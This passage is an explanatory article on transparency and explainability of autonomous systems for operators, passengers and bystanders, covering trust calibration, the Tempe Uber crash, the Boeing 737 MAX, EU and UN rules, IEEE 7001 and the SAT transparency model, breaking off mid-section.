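# Transparency and explainability of autonomous systems for the people who use them and meet them

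## What does transparency mean for an autonomous system?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. Examples include self-driving cars, drones, crewless ships, warehouse robots, and software agents that send email or buy things for someone. People still have to supervise these systems, ride in them or keep out of their way. Transparency is the degree to which these people can see what a system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Much of the research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which has long dealt with autopilots and control rooms. Other research comes from explainable AI, a branch of computer science that tries to make the output of machine-learning programs intelligible. Its main difficulty is deep neural networks, which learn from examples and whose inner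 workings even their designers struggle to understand. Self-driving cars increasingly depend on these networks.

Suppose a self-driving car on a clear road in good weather brakes hard and stops with nothing visible in front of it. Anyone inside would ask whether the car has detected a hazard they have missed or whether something has broken. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026), by Tomov, an engineer at the robotaxi company Motional, starts from much the same scene and these questions.

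The company pays a safety driver to sit behind the wheel, watch the car and take over when it makes a mistake. She is the operator, a person responsible for supervising an autonomous system, who can approve, correct or stop it. She knows from earlier shifts how the car usually behaves. She wants to know whether to use the pedals in the next second or two, and whether the car will do the same thing here tomorrow. The man in the back is a passenger, a person whom the vehicle carries and who has no responsibility for driving it. He knows only that the seat belt has just caught him, and he would like to hear that he is safe and that the car will move again. The cyclist riding behind is a bystander, someone whom an autonomous system affects without their using it. Pedestrians and firefighters can be bystanders too. The cyclist sees only the brake lights, and a warning one second earlier would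 have helped more than any explanation afterwards.

Something similar has happened. In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating sudden braking by cars from Zoox, a robotaxi company. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) links the cars' hard braking to four collisions. Each involved a "vulnerable road user" (someone without a car body around them, such as a cyclist), and three caused injuries. Zoox recalled the driving software of 258 vehicles and conceded that it may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". NHTSA's recall notice (2025) gives two examples of what could trigger the braking: a motorcyclist approaching fast from behind, and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. In the motorcyclist's case, the road ahead could have been empty, so a person looking there would not have found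 the cause. Zoox fixed the fault with a software update. Transparency helps people cope with such faults but does not replace removing them.

### Seeing into a system

Researchers use "transparent" in two nearly opposite senses, which *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) labels "seeing through" and "seeing into". A remotely operated robot is transparent in the first sense when its operator can handle a distant object as though no robot were in between. Little delay in the link and good feedback from the controls and screens make this possible.

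Transparency in the sense of seeing into a system requires the machine to be noticeable, because the person is trying to understand the machine itself. If a safety driver stopped noticing a self-driving car, they would be caught off guard when it braked. Van de Merwe and colleagues use this sense in their review of safety-critical work, and *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy* describes it as one of the most common in research on robots that share control with a person.

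Definitions also differ on whether transparency is a property of the display or an effect on the person using it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's report on AI in military teams, adopts a definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". *Transparent systems, opaque results* similarly defines it as communication that lets operators form a suitable picture of the system and a suitable level of trust. Both definitions make success part of transparency. If a display counts as transparent only when people understand it, no experiment can find that transparency failed to help. Defining transparency by what a person can see lets experiments test whether it helps, since a display can show a great deal without improving understanding. Even then, the National Academies found that studies differ widely in what information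 they put on the screen, so two experiments on "high transparency" may have little in common.

### What a display can convey

The simplest thing to show is what the system perceives. In the braking car, the screen might draw a box labelled "stopped vehicle" in the lane ahead, where the safety driver sees bare asphalt. She learns at once that the fault is in detection, not the brakes. The National Academies cite earlier work that favours showing people the raw data behind a system's assessments, because it helps them spot the system's limits and biases.

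A display can also show what the system "intends", which is shorthand for the path its planner has currently selected. The planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle that chooses the path to drive. A line on the map that ends ten metres ahead means the car will stay put, and a line that bends left means it is about to pull around the phantom vehicle into the next lane. The cyclist needs this information more than anything else the car could communicate, but cannot see the screen.

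An explanation is a statement or picture, such as "stopping for vehicle ahead", offered as the reason for a particular decision. A screen can outline a parked van, two pedestrians and a traffic light without showing which of them, if any, made the car brake.

Finally, a display can show how sure the system is, for instance by adding "55%" to the label. This may be the hardest of the four to interpret, although it looks like the easiest. The National Academies, drawing on a model by the human factors researchers Endsley and Jones, distinguish several sources of uncertainty. The data may be poor, as when the camera and the laser scanner disagree. The classification may be uncertain, because the shape could be a vehicle or a cloud of steam. The forecast may be uncertain, because a real vehicle might pull away before the car reached it. The choice of action may be uncertain even when everything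 else is settled, because stopping could turn out worse than steering around. If 55% is the chance that the shape is a vehicle, a safety driver who reads it as the chance that braking was right will misunderstand the system, even though the number is accurate.

(A scheme common in military studies, the Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency model, packs much of the same content into three levels.)

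### Situation awareness and mental models

The value of information on a screen depends on what a person makes of it. The result is usually called situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what comes next. Endsley, who defined the term this way in 1988, treats the three parts as levels. At level 1, the safety driver notices that the car is slowing, that the lane ahead is clear, and that there is a cyclist in the mirror. At level 2, she understands from these facts that the car is reacting to something that does not exist. At level 3, she anticipates that the car will stay stopped and the cyclist will reach the bumper in about two seconds. A driver who reaches level 1 but not level 2 may well spend those two seconds searching the road ahead for the hazard.

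The National Academies cite a review in which Endsley found 47 studies, in several domains, where situation awareness predicted performance. They also stress that an operator needs to be aware of the machine as well as the road, including how well the machine is working and what information it has.

A mental model is a person's working idea of how a system behaves, which they use to predict it. "This car brakes for steam" is a small mental model, and a safety driver who holds it will have a foot ready whenever she passes a steaming manhole. Situation awareness changes from second to second, while a mental model carries over from one shift to the next. It can still go out of date. After a software update, for example, the car may ignore steam and start braking for plastic bags. The National Academies point out that systems that learn change what they do over time, so training people once will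 not keep their mental models accurate.

The National Academies divide transparency into a live display of what the system is doing and explanations, given afterwards, of why it did it. The committee thinks operators in fast-moving work will decide mainly from the live display, and that explanations will mostly improve their mental models for next time. The report also describes an opposing view, that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works and must get the information they need in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. On either view, a safety driver with two seconds to react can't rely on reading a paragraph of explanation.

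### Trust and reliance

A safety driver will never understand all of the car's software, but she still has to decide how far to depend on it. Lee and See (2004) explained that decision in *Trust in Automation*, and later studies keep returning to their account. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides people's behaviour when a machine is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, to understand fully.

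Reliance means acting on a system's output or actions, which is different from saying that one trusts it. A passenger may say in a survey that he trusts the car and still grip the door handle at every junction. Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, someone who keeps a foot hovering over the pedal is relying on the car partially.

Designers should aim for appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Suppose the car brakes for obstacles that aren't there, but only near steaming manholes. The safety driver should be wary near the manholes and relaxed on the rest of the route. A moderate level of trust all day would be too high near the manholes and too low elsewhere. Raising trust is therefore not good in itself, and a reassuring display helps a passenger only if he trusted the car too little to begin with.

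Over-reliance is accepting a system's wrong decisions, as when the safety driver sits through the phantom stop while the cyclist closes in. Under-reliance is rejecting its right decisions, as she would if she pressed the accelerator when the car had in fact braked for a child hidden behind a van. Lee and See call such failures "misuse" and "disuse". *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) describes a less dramatic form of under-reliance, in which distrustful drivers keep control even though the automation would drive more safely and efficiently.

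A questionnaire alone can't show whether someone's trust is appropriate. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* points out that a direct test has to compare users' trust with independent evidence of how well the system performs. The study had no such evidence, so it instead asked users whether they thought their own trust was well placed.

Lee and See also distinguish several ways that trust forms, and the National Academies apply them to explanations. Affective trust comes from feeling safe and well treated, and a calm apology from the car's loudspeaker could produce it. Analogic trust comes from a familiar pattern, so a system that talks like a pilot can gain some of the trust people give pilots, whatever it says. Analytic trust comes from understanding the reasoning behind a decision. It is the only one of the three that requires the passenger to learn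 anything about whether the stop was warranted, and it forms most slowly because he has to follow the reasoning.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation gives the actual cause of a decision, while a plausible one sounds right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes a Motional car on a private test track that stopped whenever it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that it was stopping because it had detected the cyclist, which was plausible but wrong. An experimental display of the concepts the planner was using showed that it was not accounting for the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have ended in a collision. According to Tomov, follow-up analysis traced the stops to a backup safety system. The faithful explanation is that the emergency brake cut in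 because the car got too close, which gives the driver good reason to slow down sooner next time.

A faithful explanation reports what the system acted on, even if the system was wrong about the road. If the planner in the braking car really did react to a vehicle that wasn't there, then "stopped vehicle ahead" is a faithful explanation of the stop. The passenger, who can see that the street is empty, would probably think it nonsense, and he has no access to the software to test it.

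### What an engineer can study and a user can read

Engineers do have that access. They can replay the stop from the car's recordings, delete the suspicious sensor readings and see whether the planner still brakes. They can compute a heat map of the parts of a camera image that most influenced the output, or probe a layer of the network to find out what information it carries. This work is slow, and its results mean little to anyone without training. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a 2024 survey, distinguishes between the explainability of the model, the explanation, and the interface through which a user receives it.

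The National Academies conclude that people generally cannot absorb a long explanation when their workload is high, and that it belongs in quieter periods, such as a review after the event. Long explanations were a problem before neural networks. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, explained its conclusions by printing the chain of rules it had followed. Such traces improved trust and insight, but critics later called explanations that recite a system's entire reasoning "soliloquies", because they contain more than the listener wants and sometimes more than the listener can follow.

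An explanation can also be too short. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions*, argue that a busy driver can miss the point when an in-car robot talks too much, but has to guess when the robot leaves out the cause of something odd on the road. For the safety driver in the stopped car, "stopped vehicle ahead" is about the right length because she can read it in time to check her mirror. It does not explain why the network detected a vehicle that wasn't there, which is the engineer's question. The same label can help the engineer later. Eoin Kenny, who led the research behind the experimental display, told MIT News that the display's real-time data could also go to engineers to help them improve the system.

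## Why do people need the reasons behind a machine's decisions?

The usual answer combines four arguments, which apply to different people and require different information. One is that people need information to intervene in time. The safety driver in the braking car needs to know what the car will do next and whether it has missed anything. She needs the reason for its behaviour only if it changes what she should do with the pedals. The same argument applies to the cyclist behind, who can use only the information about what the car will do next.

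People also need to know why a system acted so that they can predict what it will do next time. This applies to anyone who meets it repeatedly, including operators, regular passengers and people who live on a street that robotaxis use. They need the real cause, stated generally enough to apply to other situations. The Motional safety driver who wrongly thought her car was stopping because it had detected a cyclist would have expected the wrong thing the next time it met one. For prediction, a plausible but false explanation can be worse than none, because it makes people confident in a wrong expectation when they would otherwise know they were unsure.

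After an injury involving an autonomous system, victims, families, investigators and courts need a record from the time of the event that shows what the system detected, what it did, and whether different software or a different action by the operator would have prevented the harm. A job applicant rejected by a program has a similar need, because it is hard to contest a decision without knowing what it was based on.

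Finally, people need information to consent to a risk. A passenger deciding whether to get into a robotaxi mostly needs to know how often such cars crash, how badly, and how that compares with the alternatives. Knowing why the car made a particular turn or stop would help him little. This argument applies less well to bystanders, because nobody asks pedestrians whether they agree to share the road with a test car. A public authority accepts the risk on their behalf, so it needs the evidence about crashes.

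### The automation conundrum

The argument that operators need reasons so they can intervene in time assumes that they are paying attention. In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley described the automation conundrum: the more reliable automation becomes, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it fails and be able to take over. After hours without incident, a supervisor comes to think that watching is unnecessary. A driver who isn't steering also loses track of the traffic and has to work out what is happening before she can respond.

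Suppose a self-driving car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 hours and its safety driver misses one mistake in ten. One mistake then goes uncorrected every 1,000 hours. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, but the driver relaxes and misses half of its mistakes, one goes uncorrected every 2,000 hours. The car is safer overall, but the driver is five times as likely to miss any given mistake. If she stopped watching altogether, one mistake would go uncorrected every 1,000 hours, the same rate as before the improvement.

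The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that "humans are very poor" at watching a machine for failures. It cited cases of poor monitoring in simulated industrial control, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship.

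### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph with one operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | Output of the driving software | Alert to the operator |
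|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects an object and labels it a vehicle, outside the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches the label between "other" and "vehicle" | None |
| 2.6 | Labels it a bicycle, still outside the car's path | None |
| 1.5 | Labels it "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | None |
| 1.2 | Labels it a bicycle in the car's path, detects an emergency, and holds back braking for one second | None |
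| 0.2 | Plans a gradual slowdown | Sound |

The software had more than five seconds of sensor data on the woman but never detected that she was walking across the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The company relied on the operator to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began.

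A tablet on the dashboard showed the route and the car's movement along it. About six seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a video. She looked up with about one second left and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

A better screen would probably not have helped, because the operator wasn't watching the road or the tablet. An attentive operator might have learned something from a label that kept changing, but could also have seen the pedestrian directly. The NTSB found that the street lighting was good enough and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

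An audible alert might have caught the operator's attention, but one that sounded when the software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, would have come barely earlier than her own glance up, which was too late. Volvo's standard collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, according to a simulation Volvo ran after the crash, and that might have been enough. Uber's system switched off both this warning and Volvo's automatic emergency brake whenever it was driving. The brake would not have needed the operator. In the simulation, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

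The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It found that the operator's knowledge of the system was not a factor. The reasons behind the car's behaviour mattered most afterwards. Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, allowed for jaywalking and removed the one-second delay. Investigators could also check the operator's account against the records. She said she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed no such activity.

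### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed were paying attention but had trouble understanding what the aircraft was doing. The first plane crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*).

Boeing had fitted the MAX with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a program that moves the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. MCAS took that angle from a single sensor, and on the Lion Air aircraft the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down although nothing was wrong with the aircraft's angle. The captain brought it back up with a switch on his control column, but MCAS could push it down again five seconds after he released the switch, and this cycle repeated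 more than twenty times.

The pilots' control column shook to warn of a stall, and messages showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed, but nothing identified MCAS or the faulty sensor. Boeing had designed an alert for disagreement between the two angle sensors, but a software error meant that it worked only on aircraft with an optional gauge, which Lion Air had not bought. The pilots could not have recognised MCAS from their training either, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals. The Independent quotes the Indonesian investigators' conclusion that the missing information "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems". In Tempe, an operator who saw the pedestrian would have known to brake whatever the software was doing. But pilots follow one checklist for unreliable airspeed and another for a tail that moves by itself, so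 they need some idea of the cause to choose the right one.

It is unclear whether the information would have saved them. The same aircraft had the same fault a day earlier, and a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew deal with it. Following an existing checklist, they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail, without knowing that MCAS existed. So a crew could choose the right action without the full explanation. But this crew had help from a pilot who wasn't busy flying, and it failed to record the shaking column or the switched-off motor in the aircraft's log. The Indonesian investigators thought the missing sensor alert mattered for maintenance too, since a record of it could have led the engineers to the faulty part. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, they recommended activating the alert.

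The second crash is evidence against relying on information alone. Before an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told airlines about the fault and which switches to use. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew switched off the motor but then could not move the tail by hand at such high speed. They appear to have turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB later argued that the crew's handling of the aircraft, including its speed, deserved more weight, but on either account, knowing about MCAS was not enough to save the aircraft.

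Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise an MCAS fault as a runaway stabiliser and correct it. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB pointed out that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms a bad sensor sets off. After the crashes, Boeing expanded the manuals and training. It also changed MCAS so that it needs two sensors to agree, activates only once for a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column.

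### Is tested performance enough?

Both cases support the view that the demand for reasons is a distraction. An automatic brake would probably have saved the pedestrian in Tempe, and a second sensor would probably have saved the Lion Air flight, without anyone receiving an explanation. Most people who ride in lifts could not describe the brake that stops a lift from falling. They rely on inspections and on lifts' long safety record.

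*Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), by the philosopher Alex John London, argues that where causal knowledge is incomplete, careful testing of a system's accuracy can matter more than an ability to explain its output. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders although it isn't settled why it helps. Trials show that both drugs work. Doctors have also adopted treatments because the theory behind them was convincing, and trials later showed that those treatments were useless or harmful. A rule that every system must be explainable could lead to deaths if it forced hospitals to choose a less accurate program.

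The philosopher Scott Robbins argues in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019) that the need for an explanation comes from the decision and not from the use of AI to make it. Refusing someone a loan requires an explanation whether a person or a machine refuses it, while many other uses of AI need none. The "catch" is that when a decision does need explaining, people who already know which considerations should settle it can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. If they don't know, they can't judge whether the machine's reasons are good ones.

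London's argument is strongest on consent. A passenger choosing a robotaxi is much like a patient taking aspirin, and a good safety record would serve him better than a description of the planner. The argument is much weaker for an operator, who, unlike a passenger, is expected to take over when the machine fails. Uber and Boeing both relied on a human to catch the machine's failures, and a company that does this has to give that person what the job requires. Removing the human from the task is often the better choice, but the company can then no longer count on that person as a safeguard.

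Testing also covers only the conditions that the testers meet. Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that concluded from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatics in those records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The pattern would have held up in a test on more records from the same hospitals, but it could have killed patients if doctors had used it to decide whom to send home. The researchers caught the problem because they could read the program's rule.

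Rare harms are especially hard to rule out by testing. If a fleet of self-driving cars causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than *r*, a company needs that chance to be at most 5%, which means driving about 3/*r* miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock applied this in *Driving to Safety* (2016) to the US rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and got 275 million miles. A large robotaxi fleet can drive that far, but its software will change several times along the way. The company then has to argue that miles driven on earlier versions are still evidence about the current one, which requires knowing something about how the system works.

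Statistics don't explain individual cases either. A cyclist injured by a car learns nothing about her own crash from the fleet's excellent average safety record. Robbins would agree that some decisions call for reasons, but his catch is a harder objection. The Uber case suggests that people can answer it by recognising a bad reason, even if they can't list all the good ones. Nobody can write down everything a driver should consider, but a system that discards a pedestrian's past positions whenever it reclassifies her is plainly defective.

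### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act of 2024 separates the duties developers have to the organisations that use their systems from the duties those organisations have to everyone else. Article 13 requires the developer of a "high-risk" system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limits and the circumstances in which it may be dangerous. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Neither article requires anyone to give information to the people affected by the system's decisions.

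Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, people can demand an explanation of some decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must affect them legally or in a similarly serious way, and they must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision, not the software's developer, must then give a clear and meaningful explanation of the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and access to essential services.

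EU lawmakers postponed much of this in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, as the start date for obligations on the listed uses. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems inside products that other EU law regulates. These dates cover Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in another part of the Act and still appears to start on the general date of 2 August 2026. But the rules defining high-risk systems were also postponed, so it is uncertain whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 before December 2027.

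These articles largely exclude cars, aircraft and ships because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws, so the injured cyclist cannot use Article 86 against the car's manufacturer. The EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, instead require manufacturers to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users.

United Nations rules take a similar approach to the one London recommends. In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulation adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must show through simulation, track tests and road trials that the system drives at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring it once it is on the road. One of the forum's two texts is a technical regulation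 that countries work into their own law, as NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains. The other, Regulation 185, lets countries recognise each other's approvals and is not yet in force. UN News expected it to take effect within about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and more than a fifth of them would have to object to block it.

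AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by a vehicle-security company, explains that some automated driving systems rely on a "fallback user" to take control on request. The UN rules require the car to check that this person is ready before handing over, and to bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an October proposal from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group that would go further by requiring the car to tell the user promptly when it has called off a handover, and why.

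*Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research company TRL, compares the recorder that investigators get to an aircraft's black box. The recorder stores time-stamped entries that help investigators reconstruct what the system did before, during and after an event, including its braking and signalling. An April 2026 proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would also require it to store images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after. That window would have covered the whole sequence in Tempe, but a log of actions and images of the road alone would not have shown that the software kept discarding the woman's previous positions. The NTSB learned that from Uber's much fuller internal data.

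Newer cars may not produce equivalent data. Some companies now use a single neural network for the whole task, from camera image to steering, with no separate step for labelling an object "bicycle". In an October 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned that such systems make it hard to see how a decision was made, reproduce it, or find the root cause of an accident. Japan proposed that the UN group consider specific requirements for these systems.

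IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineering body IEEE, comes closest to matching information to the person who needs it. Winfield, Booth, Dennis and colleagues (2021), who helped to draft it, describe it in *IEEE P7001*. The standard has a separate scale, from 0 (no transparency) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. For users, level 1 is a clear manual and level 2 is interactive training. At level 3, a user can ask why the system just did something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, they can ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 it explains its behaviour continuously. The standard does not fix the level that a product must reach, so a manufacturer could aim for 4 with operators and 1 with bystanders and say so openly. The levels measure only how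 much information the system offers, so a high level does not show that people understand it.

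## What does an operator need to see?

IEEE 7001 grades how much information a system offers. Someone designing an operator's screen also has to decide which information to show, and researchers most often use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model as a guide. An "agent" here is an autonomous system, either a robot or a program that gives advice. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 transparency experiments, eight of which used the SAT model to design their displays.

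### Three levels of information

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness into a model of agent transparency for the US Army. Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goal and the actions it proposes. Level 2 is why the agent is doing it, including its reasoning and the constraints it considered, such as a no-fly zone or a fuel shortage. Level 3 is what the agent predicts will happen, how likely the plan is to succeed, and how uncertain those predictions are. In later experiments, researchers often treat uncertainty as a separate layer to test whether showing it helps on its own.

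Endsley's levels build on one another, whereas the SAT levels are kinds of information, and a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only levels 1 and 3, the proposed action and its expected outcome. Leaving out level 2 would cause serious problems in some cases. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, points out that nobody had tested the suggestion.

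### An invented example: the drone and the boat

Suppose that a program advises an operator whether to send a drone or a boat to inspect a vessel outside a harbour. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The program scores each craft from 0 to 1 on speed, concealment and fuel. It gives speed a weight of 50%, concealment 30% and fuel 20%, and adds up the results:

- Drone: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.69
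- Boat: 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.63

The program recommends the drone, but it has no data on the fog that has rolled in. The fog halves the drone's speed score to 0.45 and cuts its total to 0.465. If the fog leaves the boat's scores unchanged, the boat is now clearly the better choice. The operator has just read a weather report that mentions the fog.

| Information | What the screen might show | What it reveals about the error |
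|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A line on the map from the base to the vessel, labelled "Send drone" | Nothing |
| Level 2 | The weights, all six scores and the conditions behind them, such as "Drone speed 0.9: clear air, light wind" | The program assumed clear air |
| Level 3 | "Drone arrives in 6 minutes, 90% chance of success" | An arrival time that may look too early |
| Uncertainty | "Arrival in 5 to 7 minutes" | Nothing, because the range also assumes clear air |

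Level 2 exposes the error if it includes the conditions the program assumed. A bar showing 0.9 for speed or the sentence "Drone recommended because it is faster" would not be enough, although the sentence faithfully explains how the program reached its advice.

Level 3 could do harm here, because the program calculates the arrival time from the same wrong speed, and a precise prediction makes a bad plan look well founded. An experienced operator might find six minutes suspicious, but she couldn't tell whether the program had got the distance, the wind or the drone wrong. If the screen showed only levels 1 and 3 to save her time, she could easily approve the drone.

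The uncertainty display fails for a different reason. A program can report uncertainty only about factors it takes into account. Bhaskara quotes a message from a real experiment, "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed", which a program can produce only if it has information about the fog.

A designer could also show how close the decision is. The drone's total is half its speed score plus 0.24, so it beats the boat only while its speed score is above 0.78. A 13% loss of speed would reverse the advice. Chen and colleagues list trade-offs between alternatives under level 2. Showing this trade-off would help even an operator who hadn't heard about the fog, because she would know that speed is the figure to check.

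### Where the levels are ambiguous

The example depends on a generous reading of level 2, and the model doesn't specify how much that level should include. Even the original report lists an agent's past performance under both level 2 and level 3. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that researchers disagreed about which information belongs at which level, and that this disagreement may explain some of their conflicting results.

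The disagreement occurs even within one project, the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. The first experiment, reported in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), treated hazards marked on the map as level 2. A later experiment put the robot's perception of its surroundings at level 1. Either choice is defensible, since rough ground is both a fact about the world and a reason for a detour.

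The later display also reduced the robot's reasoning to a single icon for its main "motivator", such as saving time. An equivalent icon for the harbour program would show the operator that speed mattered most, but it would not show the fog. Both this icon and the full list of scores and assumptions count as level 2.

Bhaskara found similar differences at the top of the scale. In one study, "high transparency" added statements of uncertainty, and in others it added predicted outcomes. In a study of convoy routes, it added the age of a report, so a warning of dense fog came with the note "1 [h]". A buyer or a regulator who is told that a screen "supports level 3" therefore learns little about what is on it.

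### Letting the operator answer back

An operator who has spotted the fog also needs a way to act on it. In the original SAT model, information flows from the agent to the person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) proposed a "dynamic" version in which information flows both ways. The operator can correct the agent's goals, reasoning or predictions, and a change to one carries through to the others.

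In the harbour, the operator would enter "fog", and the program would lower the drone's speed score, recommend the boat instead and recalculate the arrival time. If she couldn't enter this, she could only reject the advice, and the program may make the same mistake in its next recommendation. She could also change the program's priorities. If she weights concealment and speed at 40% each, the boat scores 0.66 and the drone 0.64, even in clear air.

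Under the dynamic model, the agent should also show what it has concluded about the people it works with. The squad robot's display includes an icon for what its software has classified the soldiers as doing. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a later experiment in which the robot sometimes mistook soldiers who had got down to crawl under an obstacle for soldiers taking cover from gunfire. A soldier who sees the wrong icon knows at once why the robot is behaving oddly. But when Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues wrote, the display had no controls for correcting the error, though they planned to add some.

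The idea of a two-way exchange comes partly from an earlier model by Joseph Lyons. According to Bhaskara, Lyons's 2013 model covers what a robot should convey about itself and about its understanding of the human. The information about the robot includes its purpose, its current task, and how it analyses data and senses its surroundings. Much of this overlaps with SAT levels 1 and 2, but Lyons gives more weight to how the robot works in general. For example, an operator who knows that a robot locates emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors will be wary of it when the ground sensors fail. She could learn how it works in training, which would leave more room on the screen.

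The information about the human includes who is responsible for each task and whether the operator seems tired or overloaded. The SAT model originally included neither, and the dynamic version added the division of labour. In Lyons's model, the robot could also recommend that it take over more of the work when the operator is struggling. That might help her at the time, but it would also leave her with less to do, which, given the automation conundrum, may make it harder for her to notice a failure.

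Another rival, which van de Merwe and colleagues call the Coactive System Model, uses three tests: observability, predictability and directability. The harbour program passes them if the operator can see that it assumed clear air, predict that it would choose the boat in fog, and make it take the fog into account. Directability is the most useful addition, because a screen could display every SAT level and still give her no way to change the plan. The tests are less helpful for deciding what to display, since they don't list what the operator should be able to observe. The SAT levels are a better checklist for that, even though the boundaries between them are unclear.

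### Approving, supervising and monitoring

How much of the checklist an operator needs depends on her job. Van de Merwe and colleagues sort their experiments by whether people respond to an agent's proposals, supervise agents, or only monitor them.

A US military project called IMPACT shows what approving a proposal requires. One operator manages air, ground and sea vehicles that protect a coastal base, and a program suggests how to use them. Cha and colleagues describe a laboratory version in which the program recommended plan A and offered plan B as a slightly weaker alternative. Participants had two minutes for each decision. They also received reports that the program didn't have, on things like weather and road conditions, and in three of every eight trials these reports made plan B the better choice.

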